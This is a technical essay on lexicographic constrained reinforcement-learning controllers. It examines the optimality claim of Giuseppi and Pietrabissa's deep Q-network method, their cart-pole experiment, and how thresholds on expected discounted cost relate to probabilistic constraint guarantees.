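# Constraint guarantees for learned lexicographic controllers: exact value functions, optimality and verification

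## Markov decision processes, value functions and constraints

A lexicographic controller is a decision rule that puts a ranked list of constraints before cost. In each situation, it rules out the actions that would break a constraint, starting with the most important constraint, and selects the lowest-cost action that remains. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters agree. Such controllers suit systems whose limits matter more than cost, such as a chemical reactor that must not exceed a maximum temperature even to save fuel.

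Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a controller of this kind with one neural network for each cost. They gave a guarantee that the controller is optimal in the ranked sense if the networks are exact. Both the guarantee and its assumption are stated in terms of the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.

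### States, actions and costs

A Markov decision process describes a system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. At each step, the controller observes the current state s and takes an action a. The system then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a, s′). The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state, and randomised if it chooses according to fixed probabilities.

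Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that finds policies from experience, usually maximises rewards. Control engineers minimise costs, and they call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. The mathematics is the same up to a change of sign.

A machine has two states, cool and hot, and two actions, run and rest. Resting always leaves the machine cool at the next step. Running a cool machine heats it with probability 1/4, and running a hot machine keeps it hot. Each step has cost 1 if the machine is hot at the start of the step, and cost 0 otherwise.

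The total cost of a policy is the sum of its costs over all future steps, with a cost incurred t steps from now multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Because γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends. Murphy also interprets γ as the assumption that the process ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of roughly T steps. The machine will have γ = 0.8, which corresponds to about five steps. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used γ = 0.995, which corresponds to about 200 steps, and ran their simulations for 200 steps.

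### Two action-value functions

An action-value function gives the expected total discounted cost of taking action a in state s. The two common kinds differ in what they assume the controller does afterwards. The action-value function of a policy, Q^π, assumes that the controller follows π from the next step on. The optimal action-value function, Q*, assumes that the controller minimizes that cost alone from then on.

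Each function satisfies a Bellman equation, which breaks the total into the cost of the present step and the discounted value of the next one:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( c(s, a, s′) + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) )

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( c(s, a, s′) + γ min Q*(s′, a′) )

The sums are over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The equations differ only in the last term, where Q^π uses the action the policy would take and Q* uses the action that minimizes Q*(s′, a′).

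Let π be the policy that always runs the machine. A hot machine that keeps running stays hot, so Q^π(hot, run) = 1 + 0.8 × Q^π(hot, run), which gives 5. For a cool machine, Q^π(cool, run) = 0.8 × (1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × Q^π(cool, run)), which gives 2.5. For Q*, the best later behaviour is to rest at every step, because a resting machine never heats up, so Q*(cool, rest) = 0 and Q*(hot, rest) = 1. Running a cool machine once leads to a single hot step with probability 1/4, so Q*(cool, run) = 0.8 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.2.

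| State and action | Q^π (always run) | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| cool, run | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| cool, rest | 2.0 | 0 |
| hot, run | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| hot, rest | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Running a cool machine therefore has a value of 2.5 under Q^π and 0.2 under Q*. The state, the action and the immediate cost are identical, so the whole difference comes from later steps. Q^π changes with the policy, and a policy that runs the machine when cool and rests it when hot gives 0.83 for the same action. Q* depends only on the machine, the cost and the discount factor. When there is a single cost to minimise, Q* is more useful, because a controller that takes the action with the lowest Q* in every state is optimal for that cost.

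### Learning a critic from transitions

When the transition probabilities are known, Q* can be found by applying its Bellman equation repeatedly. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. When the probabilities are unknown, a learning algorithm must use observed transitions instead. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two update rules that correspond to the two Bellman equations. SARSA updates its estimate using the next action the policy takes, so it evaluates the policy in use, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning uses the next action with the lowest estimated Q-value, whatever policy collected the data, so it estimates Q*. With a table holding one estimate per state and action, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1, given enough exploration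 and suitable learning rates.

A table is unworkable for a system with very many states or continuous ones. A deep Q-network replaces it with a neural network, the critic, which takes the state as input and has one output per action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where it beat earlier learning methods on six of seven video games. In cost form, the controller acts, sometimes at random to explore, and stores each transition (state, action, cost, next state) in a memory. The training algorithm draws a random batch from the memory, which breaks up the strong correlation between successive transitions. For each transition in the batch, it computes a target equal to the observed cost plus γ times the lowest value that an older, frozen copy of the network gives for the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights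 to reduce the squared difference between the target and the current output. Using the frozen copy keeps the targets from shifting with every adjustment. Because the target takes the minimum over actions, the trained critic is an estimate of Q*.

The convergence proof for tables does not carry over to function approximators such as neural networks. Murphy recounts a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, and a linear approximator with eight weights can represent it exactly. Yet a standard update rule drives the weights to infinity when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Frozen copies and random batches make such failures rarer in practice, but they do not make the critic exact.

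### Adding constraints

A constrained Markov decision process has several costs at once. One is the primary cost. Each of the others, the constraint costs, counts violations of one constraint and has a threshold K. The problem is to find a policy π that minimises

J₀(π), subject to J₁(π) ≤ K₁, …, J_C(π) ≤ K_C,

where J₀ is the expected total primary cost, J₁ to J_C are the expected total constraint costs, and the expectation covers both the starting state and everything random that follows. A policy that meets all the thresholds is feasible, whatever its primary cost. In a reactor the primary cost might be energy use, and the constraint cost might be 1 for every step above the maximum temperature.

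Since the thresholds apply to expectations, a feasible policy can still violate a constraint on a particular run. Bloor and colleagues call this kind of guarantee statistical safety and consider it too weak for most chemical plants. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a policy can stay within its budget on average and still occasionally take an unsafe action. There is more than one way to relate a threshold on expected cost to a stated probability of staying safe.

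The machine becomes a constrained problem once resting has a price. Let each step of rest cost 1 in lost output, as the primary cost, and let the cost of hot steps be the constraint cost, with K = 1. A machine that starts cool then has these totals:

| Policy | Primary cost | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 2.5 |
| Run when cool, rest when hot | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always rest | 5 | 0 |

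Always running is infeasible. Of the deterministic policies that meet the threshold, the cheapest is to run when cool and rest when hot.

### Weighted penalties

A common shortcut is to multiply each constraint cost by a weight, add it to the primary cost and minimise the sum with an ordinary algorithm. For the machine, weights below 0.5 produce the policy that always runs, weights between 0.5 and 5 produce the policy that runs when cool and rests when hot, and weights above 5 produce permanent rest. The calculation does not use the threshold K = 1, so an engineer who tightened it to 0.5 would need a weight above 5 but could discover this only by solving the problem again.

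Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. A weight sets the rate at which cost is traded against violation, and it determines the level of violation only indirectly, so finding an acceptable weight takes repeated training. In one of their examples, a search for a network with half its parameters set to zero took seven full training runs. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa had the same difficulty with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Their weighted controller had to limit force, pole angle and cart position together. Finding the weights 1, 5 and 25 for a violation target of 5% took an extensive grid search, and they would have had to train again for a target of 15%.

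In some problems no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the aim is to minimise cos x, for an angle x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the angle whose sine equals ε. Every weight below 1 produces 90°, which breaks the constraint, and every weight above 1 produces 0°, which satisfies the constraint but gives the largest possible value of cos x. At a weight of exactly 1, 0° and 90° are both minimisers, but the solution is not.

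The machine shows a milder version of the problem once randomised policies are allowed. A controller that runs the machine when cool, and when hot rests it with probability 3/4, has a constraint cost of 1 and a primary cost of 0.75, and no policy within the threshold has a lower primary cost. Minimising the weighted sum never selects this policy uniquely, because it ties with two deterministic policies at a weight of 0.5 and has a higher weighted sum than one of them at every other weight. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple constrained problem whose optimal policy no linear combination of rewards can induce.

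Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the typical way to solve a constrained Markov decision process. It removes much of the manual tuning, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend it over fixed weights. The difficulty with ties remains, however, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the classical forms of the method can also miss the optimal policy. Fixed weights are still reasonable for soft preferences, where the designer wants some trade-off between the objectives.

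### Ranking instead of weighing

Under a ranking, the controller compares two outcomes on the most important constraint first, moves to the next constraint only if they tie, and compares primary costs last. No saving in primary cost can therefore offset a constraint violation. If no policy meets every threshold, the constrained problem has no solution, but a ranking still determines which constraint to give up first.

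*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driver who crosses a country by toll roads and wants the most pleasant journey that keeps the tolls within a budget. Suppose the budget is 60 euros and there are three routes: a dull one for 20 euros, a pretty one for 55 and a spectacular one for 90. The driver should choose the pretty route. A weighted sum of tolls and scenery could favour any of the three, depending on how many euros a good view is worth, but the budget makes that valuation unnecessary. The state must include the money left as well as the city, because the city alone does not determine which roads the driver can still afford.

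Without the budget, a driver who strictly ranked tolls over scenery would take the dull road, because 20 euros is less than 55. With a threshold, all tolls up to 60 euros count as equal, so scenery decides. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) study the strict form in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and stress that it differs in kind from maximising one reward under a constraint on another. They also observe that there is generally no straightforward way to write a ranked task as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to prioritise a lesser objective.

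To apply a thresholded ranking at each step, a controller needs to know what every constraint cost and the primary cost will total for each action. For the two-state machine, a few lines of arithmetic give these totals. For a reactor or a moving cart, critics trained on a finite record of transitions estimate them. The guarantee of Giuseppi and Pietrabissa assumes that the critics are exact, which leaves the question of what can be claimed about a controller that uses learned ones.

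## The lexicographic controller and the optimality claim made for it

The method originated in telecommunications. Panfili and Pietrabissa (2013), in *A lexicographie approach to constrained MDP Admission Control*, studied call admission control, in which a network accepts or refuses each new connection. They modelled the task as a Markov decision process with several constraints, ranked the constraints, and tested in simulation a controller that learned while it operated. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the older idea of ranking to Waltz's hierarchical criteria for optimisation, which Gábor and colleagues later extended to reinforcement learning.

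Giuseppi and Pietrabissa moved the learning offline and trained one deep Q-network, or critic, for each cost. During operation, the controller compares the critics' outputs for the current state with the thresholds and uses one of the critics to choose the action.

### The action rule

Number the constraints 1 to C in order of priority, and let Q₁ to Q_C be their critics, K₁ to K_C their thresholds and Q₀ the critic for the primary cost. In state s, the controller builds a series of shrinking sets of actions:

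A₀(s) = all the actions available in s

A_c(s) = the actions a in A_{c−1}(s) with Q_c(s, a) ≤ K_c, for c = 1, …, C

If the last set, A_C(s), is not empty, the controller takes the action in it with the lowest Q₀. Otherwise it finds the first constraint c for which A_c(s) is empty and takes the action in A_{c−1}(s) with the lowest Q_c. In that case it ignores the primary cost and all constraints ranked below c.

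Suppose a reactor has a temperature limit as its first constraint and an emissions limit as its second, and that in some state the three critics give these values:

| Action | Temperature critic | Emissions critic | Operating-cost critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the feed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Add coolant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Open a vent | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Carry on | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With thresholds of 2 for temperature and 3 for emissions, the first comparison removes "carry on" and the second removes nothing. Of the three remaining actions, opening a vent costs the least. Other thresholds lead to other choices from the same critic values:

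| Temperature threshold | Emissions threshold | Actions that meet both | Action taken | Deciding critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | cut, coolant, vent | open a vent | operating cost |
| 2 | 1 | cut, coolant | add coolant | operating cost |
| 2 | 0.05 | none | cut the feed | emissions |
| 0.3 | 3 | none | add coolant | temperature |

In the third row, carrying on would produce no emissions, but the higher-ranked temperature constraint has already excluded it, and a lower-ranked constraint cannot bring it back. The fallback then selects cutting the feed over adding coolant. This lowers the emissions value only from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises the operating cost from 5 to 9, an increase to which the rule gives no weight.

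*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets out a nearly identical procedure for agents that must obey norms. When no action reaches an objective's threshold, this procedure keeps the best actions for that objective and uses lower-ranked objectives to break ties. Exact ties between neural network outputs are rare, so the two procedures will usually choose the same action.

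### How the critics are trained

Each critic learns from stored transitions in the manner of an ordinary deep Q-network. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, the training target for cost c is

y_c = c_c(s, a, s′) + γ min Q_c(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over all the actions in A₀(s′). The thresholds and the other critics do not enter the formula. Each critic therefore estimates Q* for its own cost, as if the controller had no other cost to consider from the next step on.

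In the reactor example, this can be far from what the controller will do. Suppose a transition has an operating cost of 1 and ends in the state tabulated above, with thresholds of 2 and 3 and γ = 0.995. In that state, carrying on has the lowest operating-cost value, 0, so the target is 1 + 0.995 × 0 = 1. But because of the temperature constraint, the controller would open a vent instead. That action has an operating-cost value of 2, so a target computed from it would be 1 + 0.995 × 2 = 2.99.

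*gTLO* (2022) identifies the same assumption in earlier thresholded methods, whose updates assume that the next action will be chosen for the current objective alone. Li and Czarnecki had already used a different target in their driving controller, where the update for each objective considers only the next actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow. The highest-ranked objective has no such restriction, so its critic learns by ordinary Q-learning. Once that critic has settled, the next objective becomes an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions in each state, and so on down the ranking.

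### The optimality claim

The guarantee concerns the thresholded lexicographic order, which treats all values within a threshold as equal. For a policy with constraint costs J₁ to J_C and primary cost J₀, this amounts to comparing the lists

( max(J₁, K₁), …, max(J_C, K_C), J₀ )

entry by entry, with the lower number winning at the first difference. With thresholds of 2 and 3, a policy with constraint costs 1.5 and 2.9 beats one with constraint costs 0.2 and 3.4, whatever their primary costs. The two policies tie on the first constraint, since both are within the threshold, and only the first policy meets the second constraint.

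If a feasible policy exists, the best policy in this order also solves the constrained problem. The first C entries of every feasible policy equal the thresholds, and every infeasible policy exceeds the threshold in at least one of these entries. The best policy is therefore a feasible one with the lowest primary cost.

Property 2 of Giuseppi and Pietrabissa states that the controller is lexicographically optimal if the networks are exact. The claim is attractive because the controller would only have to compare a few numbers in the current state, rather than whole policies, which are usually too many to compare. It depends heavily on what "exact" means. The networks could be equal to the action-value function of the controller's own policy or, as the training targets suggest, to Q* for each cost.

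The paper's Remark 1 covers the case where no feasible policy exists. A running plant still needs an action, and the lexicographic rule picks one that keeps the higher-ranked constraints satisfied and reduces the violation of the first constraint it cannot meet.

Q* is the lowest cost that any later behaviour can achieve. If the critics equal Q*, an empty set A_c(s), which triggers the fallback, therefore proves that no policy starting from s can meet the first c constraints together. The converse does not hold, because an action passes the test if some later behaviour would keep its cost within the threshold, and the controller may not behave that way.

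Li and Czarnecki warned about this two years before Property 2 appeared. They noted that applying a fixed threshold separately in each state can produce a policy that misses the threshold, even when another available policy would meet it everywhere. They wrote that such policies "can be arbitrarily bad" and concluded that fixed thresholds suit only problems that tolerate small local imperfections. The problem lies in the logic of the rule, so training the critics better would not fix it.

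Their own controller accepts an action if its value on an objective falls short of the best available action's by no more than a chosen slack. If the slack is at most ε at each step and the critics are exact, the total loss on that objective is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.995, a slack of 0.01 per step could add up to a loss of 2. The bound is relative to the best achievable value, so it does not by itself guarantee that a cost stays below a stated threshold K.

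### Changing a threshold without retraining

The method's clearest practical gain is that an engineer can change the thresholds after training. The thresholds appear only in the action rule, so changing them affects which actions pass the comparison but not the critics. The four rows of the reactor's second table all use the same three trained networks. A weighted-penalty controller, by contrast, would need retraining.

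This gain arises because each target minimises over all actions, so the critics do not depend on the thresholds. The same minimisation makes the critics optimistic about later steps. Under Li and Czarnecki's targets, the critic for operating cost would learn from the actions that the temperature and emissions constraints allow. Its values would be closer to what the controller can achieve, but changing either limit would make them out of date. Tightening the temperature limit would also require retraining the emissions critic.

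Separate critics also make the controller modular. Li and Czarnecki point out that each objective passes only a set of acceptable actions to the next, so a hand-written rule can replace the network for any objective. For example, a car could use a learned critic for safety and a fixed program for traffic rules. However, the designer must train, store and run one network for each cost.

The designer must still choose the thresholds. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls the thresholded form more controversial than a strict ranking because the choice of threshold values may be somewhat arbitrary. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa start from a probability of meeting each constraint, which is easier to justify to a user than a bare threshold, but the controller needs a way to convert that probability into a limit on expected discounted cost.

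### The cart-pole experiment

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa tested the method on their simulated cart and pole. At each step the controller pushed the cart with one of five forces. The primary cost penalised force, and the two constraints required the pole's angle to stay within 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) and the cart's position within 0.1 metres. Each test consisted of 100 episodes of 200 steps.

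They compared six controllers. Two were lexicographic and used the same critics with different thresholds. Lex(5) allowed violations 5% of the time, and Lex(15) allowed them 15% of the time. Another was the weighted-penalty controller tuned for the 5% target.

Under Lex(5), the cart was out of position in 0.3% of steps, below the 5% allowed, yet the position critic determined the action in 85% of steps. Under the action rule, that critic determines the action only when none of the remaining actions meets the position threshold. So in about 17,000 of the 20,000 steps, the critic's values implied that the controller could not meet the position constraint, although the cart was out of position in only about 60 steps.

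A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. If each step out of position has a cost of 1, a steady violation rate of 0.3% gives a discounted total of 0.003/(1 − 0.995) = 0.6, while a steady rate of 5% gives 10. With exact critics, the position critic would decide a step only when the expected future cost exceeded the threshold. It decided 85% of steps, and the average future cost was about 0.6, so the threshold could not have been much above 0.7. Therefore, either the threshold was much stricter than a long-run violation rate of 5%, or the position critic greatly overestimated future violations.

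Both explanations imply caution, which can increase the force used because the controller ignores force whenever the position critic chooses the action. The primary critic chose the action in at most 15% of the steps, so Lex(5) worked as a position controller for most of the test. A less cautious threshold or a more accurate critic might have reduced the force used.

The published figures for force also need care, because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives two values for the primary cost as 72.8 and 12.3, but the table gives 73.8 and 22.3. Two of the figures for Lex(15) are also swapped between the text and the table. These discrepancies remain in the October 2020 version, in which Giuseppi and Pietrabissa corrected an error in one equation of the journal article.

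The experiment is evidence that the procedure can work with trained networks. The procedure produced a controller that kept the cart in position almost all the time, and a second controller for a different target without further training. Both results are useful to an engineer choosing between this method and a weighted penalty.

The experiment is weak evidence for Property 2, because the property is a conditional statement about exact networks and the networks tested were approximations. If Lex(5) had performed badly, errors in the critics could have explained the result. Its low violation rate does not confirm the property either, since an overcautious controller would also have a low rate. Testing optimality would require knowing the lowest force cost that any policy within the constraints could achieve, and beating a weighted controller does not establish that minimum. A small problem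 with known transition probabilities would be a better test, because the exact values and the best policy could be computed and compared with the controller's choices.

### Related controllers and later tests

Driving is a natural application for these controllers because safety ranks above speed. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines one deep Q-network for safety with another for speed. Each network has its own inputs and rewards, but both choose among the same four high-level actions, such as speeding up gently or braking. The acceptable actions are the one with the highest value in the safety network and any other whose value reaches a set fraction of that maximum. The speed network then chooses among them. As in Li and Czarnecki's controller, the cut-off moves with the best available value, so even in a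 dangerous state actions are judged relative to the safest one available.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) tests the combination of separately trained critics more directly. In its simulation, an agent starts at a random point on a plane and must reach a goal area at the top, with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U in between. Avoiding the obstacle has priority over reaching the goal. Rietz and colleagues trained a separate critic for each task. They used the obstacle critic to remove any action whose value was too far below that of the best action for avoiding collisions, and the goal critic to choose among the rest.

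The combined agent never hit the obstacle, although it had no training on the combined task. But from some starting points in the middle, it drove up into the hollow of the U and stayed there. The goal critic had learned to value states as if the agent could always head for the goal, but inside the hollow the avoidance critic ruled out the actions that led through the wall. Earlier researchers called this kind of error the illusion of control.

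Rietz and colleagues then retrained the goal critic, using only the original training data, with a target that considered only the actions the avoidance critic allowed. The retrained critic gave lower values to the inside of the hollow, and the agent learned to drive out and around the obstacle. Its performance matched that of a reference path-planning algorithm. They also tested both stages on a simulated robot arm with a nine-dimensional action space. With the combined critics, the arm avoided a forbidden region from the start, and retraining improved its performance considerably.

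Unlike Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's controller, theirs handles continuous actions, chooses among them partly at random, and uses a slack in place of a fixed threshold. But both methods share the part that failed, a lower-priority critic that minimises or maximises over actions the controller will not be free to take. The experiment supports the ranking as a way to protect the top constraint, but it counts against the claim that the same critics also give the best result on the lower-ranked objective. The repair makes the lower critic depend on the constraint above it, so some threshold changes then require retraining.

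The most recent assessment is in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, where Lu and Yi (2026) place Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's method in a group of learning and control approaches that they consider useful in computation or in practice. They add that these methods typically lack finite-sample guarantees for the original chance event. Such a guarantee would prove that a given amount of data is enough to bound the probability that the policy learned from those data violates the constraint. Property 2 does not provide this proof, because it assumes exact networks and does not establish how much data a trained network would need to be close enough to exact.

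## What it means to satisfy a constraint with a given probability

A requirement to keep a cart's pole within its angle limit "with 95% probability" could mean that the pole is within the limit 95% of the time, or that it stays within the limit throughout 95% of runs. A controller can satisfy the first reading and still break the limit on every run. Two other readings are also common, and a threshold on expected discounted cost does not exactly match any of the four.

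### Four statements with the same percentage

A run has N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1. The variable u_t is 1 if step t violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and δ is the tolerated violation probability, here 0.05.

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time share | E[(u₀ + u₁ + … + u_{N−1}) / N] ≤ δ |
| Run risk | P(u_t = 1 for at least one t) ≤ δ |
| Overrun probability | P(C > L) ≤ δ |
| Unsafe-start probability | P(V(s₀) > K) ≤ δ |

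In the third row, C is the total constraint cost of a single run, which varies from run to run, and L is a limit on C. In the fourth row, s₀ is a randomly drawn starting state and V(s₀) is the expected constraint cost from that state under the policy.

The time share is an average over both steps and runs, so it is an expected cost, which ordinary reinforcement learning methods can estimate and reduce.

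A limit on run risk is a joint chance constraint, because the condition must hold at every step of the run. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with a stage-wise chance constraint, which limits P(u_t = 1) separately at each step. For a known system and policy, a backward recursion gives the probability of staying safe, which is 0 from an unsafe state and otherwise the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by their likelihood. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses similar recursions for the probability of reaching a target, with or without staying safe on the way.

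The run risk can be very different from the time share. If the two-state machine runs when cool and rests when hot, it is hot for a fifth of the time in the long run. A cool machine stays cool at each step with probability 3/4, so it avoids the hot state for the next ten steps with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, and the run risk is 94.4%.

The overrun probability matters when a run draws on a fixed supply. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, gives the example of a robot that collects items on battery power. Even if the robot's average energy use is below the battery's capacity, the battery can still run out on many trips. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes limits on expected cumulative cost from limits on the probability that cumulative cost exceeds a threshold.

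A limit on the unsafe-start probability needs two numbers. K determines which starting states count as unsafe, and δ limits how often they may be drawn. The average expected cost over starting states can meet a threshold even when some states far exceed it. If a tenth of the states have an expected cost of 100 and the rest have 0, the average is 10, which meets a threshold of 10. Tests on sampled starting states can support a claim that the unsafe-start probability is within its limit, but this is not a claim about run risk. If at most 5% of starting states have a run risk above 1%, the overall run risk could still be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 5.95%.

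### How many runs a 5% time share allows

In a 200-step run, a time share of 5% means an average of 10 violating steps per run. Very different controllers have this average:

| Pattern of violations | Time share | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 violates at all 200 steps | 5% | 5% |
| 1 run in 5 violates at 50 steps | 5% | 20% |
| 1 run in 2 violates at 20 steps | 5% | 50% |
| Every run violates at 10 steps | 5% | 100% |

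The run risk is at least 5%, because a run without violations adds nothing to the average and a run with violations adds at most its full length. If each step independently had a 5% chance of violating the constraint, 99.996% of runs would contain a violation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a controller can meet a limit on expected cost and still violate the constraint in every run. The two requirements are equivalent only when δ is 0.

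Giuseppi and Pietrabissa report their cart-pole results as time shares. Under Lex(5), the pole was outside its angle limit in 0.6% of steps, well below the 5% target. But they drew the starting angle uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 radians, and the limit was 0.03. About 40% of runs therefore began in violation, and no controller could have brought the run risk for the angle below 40%. The cart always started within its position limit, so the run risk for position did depend on the controller. We can barely estimate that risk from the published time share, because about 60 violating steps could have come from one of the 100 runs or from 60 of them.

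*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) plots the fraction of training episodes with at least one violation for a humanoid robot and a drone. That fraction estimates run risk directly.

### From a stated fraction to the threshold K

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa convert the stated fraction δ into a threshold on expected discounted cost. Suppose every step violates the constraint with the same probability δ, and the run never ends. The expected discounted cost is then

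δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ),

so they set K = δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.995, K is 10.

The aim is to limit violations regardless of when they occur, but a discounted total depends on their timing. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the violation probabilities p_t, in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. With γ = 0.995, the first step of a 200-step run has about 2.7 times the weight of the last. The threshold therefore limits the discounted share of time spent in violation, which equals the ordinary share when the violation probability is constant and the run never ends.

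The cart-pole runs lasted 200 steps. If costs stop there, the discount factors add up to 126.6 instead of 200, and K = 10 has these effects:

| Violations in a 200-step run | Time share | Discounted cost | Within K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate of about 7.9% | 7.9% | 10.0 | yes |
| All of the last 25 steps | 12.5% | 9.8 | yes |
| All of the first 10 steps | 5% | 9.8 | yes |
| All of the first 11 steps | 5.5% | 10.7 | no |

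A threshold of 6.3 would bring the permitted steady violation rate back to 5%. The threshold would have to be 3.77, the discounted cost of violating the constraint in each of the last ten steps, to keep the share of time spent in violation at or below 5% regardless of when the violations occur.

The problem remains even if the run never ends. A controller that obeys the constraint until step 598 and violates it at every step from then on has a discounted cost of 9.98, so it passes, although the long-run share of time it spends violating the constraint is 100%.

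These totals are all measured from the start of the run, but the lexicographic controller repeats the comparison in each state and restarts the discounting there. At step 175, violations in all of the remaining 25 steps would give a discounted total of 23.6, so a critic that predicted them exactly would output a value above the threshold. But by then the controller may have no action left that avoids them.

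The constraint cost can stay within its threshold even when the pole falls, because the target in Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's training procedure adds no future cost after a terminal state. The system reaches a terminal state when the pole tips beyond 0.21 radians or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. If the pole crosses its 0.03-radian limit and falls within ten steps, the constraint cost is at most 10.

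Murphy interprets γ as the probability that a run continues after each step, so the discounted cost equals the expected number of violating steps before the run ends. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes this correspondence. With γ = 0.995, 63% of runs end within 200 steps, and some last much longer. This model suits a machine that may be switched off at any moment better than a test of fixed length.

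### The union bound

The union bound, or Boole's inequality, states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it to get from expected cost to run risk:

P(at least one violation) ≤ P(u₀ = 1) + … + P(u_{N−1} = 1) = E[number of violating steps].

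Keeping the expected number of violating steps at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the run risk at or below 5%. Over 200 steps, that limit of 0.05 steps is a time share of 0.025%, which is 200 times stricter than a time share of 5%.

The bound is more conservative when violations cluster in the same runs. The expected number of violating steps equals the run risk multiplied by the average number of violating steps in runs that have any, so the bound overstates the run risk by a factor of that average. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation, and a pole that leaves its range stays out for 20 steps. The expected number of violating steps is then 1, so the bound on the run risk is 100%. If the designer tightens the controller until the expected number is 0.05, and violations still last 20 steps, the bound is 5% but the true run risk is 0.25%.

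If violations are independent and occur at a rate of 0.025% per step, the true run risk is 4.88% and the bound is 5%. *FPR* (2018) similarly describes the summed bound as tight when the total probability of collision with a set of obstacles is small. But successive steps of a run are seldom independent, and *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) observes that the gap between the bound and the true risk grows as the path is divided more finely. Halving a simulation's time step roughly doubles the number of violating steps, and therefore the bound, but hardly changes the chance of leaving the safe range. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) accounts for the dependence between steps and obtains considerably tighter upper bounds, as well as lower bounds that show how conservative the upper bounds still are.

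Charging an undiscounted cost of 1 for only the first violation makes the expected total cost equal to the probability that a run fails (the run risk), because the total is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) do this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* by ending the run when it enters an error state. If the plant keeps running after a violation, the state must also record whether one has already occurred.

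Discounting makes the union bound weaker, because late violations count for less. In a 200-step run with γ = 0.995, the last step has a discount factor of 0.369. The run risk can therefore be as high as the expected discounted cost divided by 0.369, and a guarantee of 5% requires

K = 0.05 × 0.369 = 0.018.

This is about 540 times stricter than K = 10. Mestres and colleagues derive the correction for discounting. Without it, a per-step allowance of 0.05/200 would guarantee only that the run risk is at most 8.6%.

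Paternain and colleagues also emphasise that the guarantee stops at the chosen horizon. Extending it to 1,000 steps would require tightening the threshold to about 0.0003. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that a limit of δ on expected discounted violations ensures a joint chance constraint at the same level δ, but only if γ is large enough and the horizon short enough.

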